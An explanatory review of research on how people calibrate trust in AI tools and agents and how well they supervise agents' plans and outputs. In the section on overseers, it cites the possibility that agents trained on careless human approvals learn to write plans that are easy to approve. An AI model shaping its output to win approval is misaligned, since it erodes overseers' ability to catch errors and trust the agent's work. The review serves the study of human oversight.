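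Keller and Rice tested which reaction people have in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice they could accept or ignore, and the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in the reliable one beside it, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

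The faulty aid made up half the system when there were two gauges. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, and the effect remained even when only one of eight aids was unreliable. False alarms did more damage than missed faults.

Rice and colleagues also tested the effect by asking 94 people to imagine a flight. They told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and those people also trusted the autopilot, flaps and landing gear less. In a second study with 120 people, a faulty fuel warning light lowered trust in a rental car's other devices, including its brakes. Trust fell more for some devices than for others.

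Some spillover is sensible, because the steps of an AI agent usually run on the same language model. Similarly, an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear. But it is a mistake to keep relying on a general impression of the agent after seeing good evidence about a particular step.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether trust in a single simulated AI assistant spills over from one task to another. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the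 AI's chance of being right next time.

For every 10 points of extra confidence in the AI at the end of one task, participants began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Someone who finished trip planning with 80% confidence instead of 40% would start the next task 12 to 16 points higher. Most of the difference disappeared between tasks, so people kept the tasks fairly separate. Biswas and colleagues treat resetting confidence completely for each task as the rational response, which seems too strict when the same assistant does all three.

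Participants also changed their minds slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner whose initial belief counts for as much as n₀ past results. If m is the learner's current belief and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, result number t changes the belief by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

The researchers estimated n₀ for each person by asking them how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. The actual changes were about half as large as the formula predicts.

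Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that an AI's answers are right, gives that belief the same weight as five past results, and then sees the AI get three of ten answers right. An ideal learner's confidence would fall to (0.8 × 5 + 3) / 15, or 47%. A person who adjusts half as much ends at 63%, and still thinks the AI is more likely to be right than wrong at a task where it fails 70% of the time.

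### Do errors on easy tasks cost more trust?

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected people to react more strongly when an AI tool fails at a simple task than at a hard one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, they tested this on 577 American adults, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a row of three boxes to a branching diagram with seven. They guessed whether each attempt would succeed and earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The researchers made the tool fail once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

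Participants then saw eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote instructions for the tool, and won 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Participants saw no results until the end, so everything they knew about the tool's record came from the first phase.

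The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones, though the gap is closer to one cent before rounding. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the data make a gap of more than about three cents unlikely.

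Two results suggest that easy errors matter to some people. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them dropped slightly more after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones.

Bidding about the same after easy and hard errors was reasonable on average, because participants who had seen the same number of errors had seen the same success rate. But we can't tell from average bids whether people learned where the tool fails. Suppose the tool fails at all five simple diagrams and succeeds at all five complex ones. Someone who notices the pattern should bid almost nothing on new simple diagrams and almost 50 cents on new complex ones, while someone who remembers only that the tool works half the time should bid 25 cents on everything.

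If half the new diagrams are simple, both people bid about 25 cents on average. But if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents, the first person earns 12.5 cents per diagram and the second earns 6.25. Anthis and colleagues didn't publish separate bids for simple and complex diagrams, so we can't tell which kind of person was more common.

The bids also suggest that people reacted weakly to the number of errors. Someone indifferent to risk who bids 27 cents for a chance at 50 cents expects a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The success rate people had watched fell much further, from 90% to 50%. But the bids don't measure trust in the tool alone, because they also depend on how well participants thought they could write the instructions.

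### Consultants who followed GPT-4

The best-known experiment on uneven AI abilities measured how well people worked with AI, not how much they trusted it. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks, with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

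The researchers chose another task so that the model would get it wrong. Consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with interview notes, and the figures alone pointed to the wrong conclusion. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result no longer shows what current AI can do. The 19-point difference also doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers picked the task to make the model fail. The finding about people is probably less dated. Many of these professionals could have solved the problem themselves but didn't recognise that they shouldn't follow the model on it.

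### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers an economic model of why people find it hard to learn where an AI fails. Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, so estimates are less dependable farther from a known point. If a task is at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

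ab / (a + b)

In the middle of a gap of length 2 between known points, the error is 0.5. In the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 2, but one unit from the edge of that gap it is 0.875. Users can't see where the known points are, so a success is good evidence about very similar tasks but weak evidence about tasks farther along the line, which may lie in the middle of a long gap.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walk across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If builders double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans, and the walker knows no more about where they are.

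Higher reliability can make an AI's weaknesses harder to discover through experience. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a user needs 29 attempts if the AI fails at a kind of task 10% of the time, and 299 if it fails 1% of the time.

Users can also learn how reliable an AI is at one task from its results on similar tasks, which Gans models as drawing a map of its reliability. Learning is slow if tasks differ in many ways, or if reliability changes sharply between tasks that look alike. A user who could see the map would use the AI where it is reliable and avoid it elsewhere. The AI could then be worth using even for someone who should refuse it without a map.

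The model is theoretical, and its results depend on its assumptions. The averages of 5 and 6.8 metres differ because the first counts every span once, regardless of length. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would give 6.8 metres. Real tasks are also spread unevenly. If developers concentrate on common requests, an ordinary user may spend most of their time on short spans.

### Supervising an agent's plan and its execution

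In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both, and some neither. At each stage, they said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for participants who could change nothing.

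| Task | Plan fully correct | People who judged the plan correctly | Runs that succeeded | People who judged the execution correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | No | 11% | 0% | 48% |
| Pay a credit card | No | 21% | 78% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | No | 10% | 44% | 51% |
| Set an alarm | Yes | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Book flights | Yes | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Plan a trip | Yes | 81% | 6% | 37% |

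People trusted most plans, good or bad. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into a step that could carry out only one, so the agent always left one out. Only 11% of participants distrusted that plan, but 48% distrusted the result after seeing the execution. People can therefore judge two stages differently when the second gives them new evidence. The trip task went wrong after the planning stage. The agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and most people missed the error.

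The scores understate how well people judged plans. He et al. asked participants whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The imperfect credit card plan led to a correct outcome 78% of the time.

Taking part didn't make people better at judging the agent's plans and executions. In all four groups, they judged about half the plans and two-thirds of the executions correctly. Editing slightly improved the plan for the currency task but made perfect plans worse. Correcting the agent's actions raised success on the trip task from 6% to 23%. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make fewer and subtler planning errors.

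A sensible plan can also distract people from a badly executed step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to check answers an agent had found on the web. Those who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, which may explain part of the gap.

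Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily recognised the code that failed the checks, but they often missed the faulty code that passed, while feeling highly confident.

Even when people know that something went wrong, they may blame the wrong part. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 people played a naval battle game with advice from one AI on defence and another on attack. Players saw the effects of each decision only later. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. Similarly, an employee who learns only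 that a customer received the wrong refund might start checking the agent's arithmetic when the agent had misread the policy.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it, partly because of how current agents are designed. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on those careless approvals, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further.

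Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and did no experiment of their own. Their strongest evidence comes from decades of work on older automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation deprives operators of the practice they need when it fails. For AI agents, they rely more on users' own accounts and early studies of programmers. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence that supervisors catch fewer errors. They present the training loop as a possibility.

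The best reply is that people can check less without checking badly. If an agent is almost always right at a step, reading every result wastes time, and under the rule for deferring a step, the agent would do it alone. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed also said they watched agents more closely when the work was important or risky.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the related objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

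Reserving close attention for risky work helps only if people can tell which work is risky, and the coding experiment casts doubt on whether they can. But Dissanayake and colleagues compared different kinds of defect, not the same people before and after months of using agents, so their results don't show that supervising agents had made anyone worse at catching errors. A company could test for such a decline directly with a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, planting known errors in the agent's output and measuring what share its reviewers catch. If that share falls over several months while the planted errors stay equally difficult, the reviewers' skill or attention is declining.

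### Remedies that researchers have tested

The obvious remedy is to tell people how reliable the agent is at each step. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), one of the gauge experiments, comes closest to testing this. It used four gauges with aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but they still largely treated the aids as a group. Rabanser and colleagues call for research on whether measured reliability would guide users' trust in AI agents better than the agents' own stated confidence.

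*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw how confident the AI was in each recommendation. They accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. The paper also reports that when answers were worded cautiously, people accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate.

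Explaining an AI's answers only sometimes helps people judge when to rely on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants relied on it too little, because they would have done better by accepting every answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when people solved hard mazes, but not easy or medium ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they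 relied on the AI.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's work. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence for it. Twelve people each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the old one. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old. They took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. These figures are rough because so few people took part, but a display that speeds up review and makes reviewers more confident when they are wrong could do harm.

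Changing which actions people see may have more effect than changing how they see those actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct them.

A shop that knows its agent is weak at exceptions could have an employee record a decision on each one before seeing the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose this because people tend to agree with a recommendation they see before forming their own view. Deciding first takes longer than approving a draft, and they also note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.
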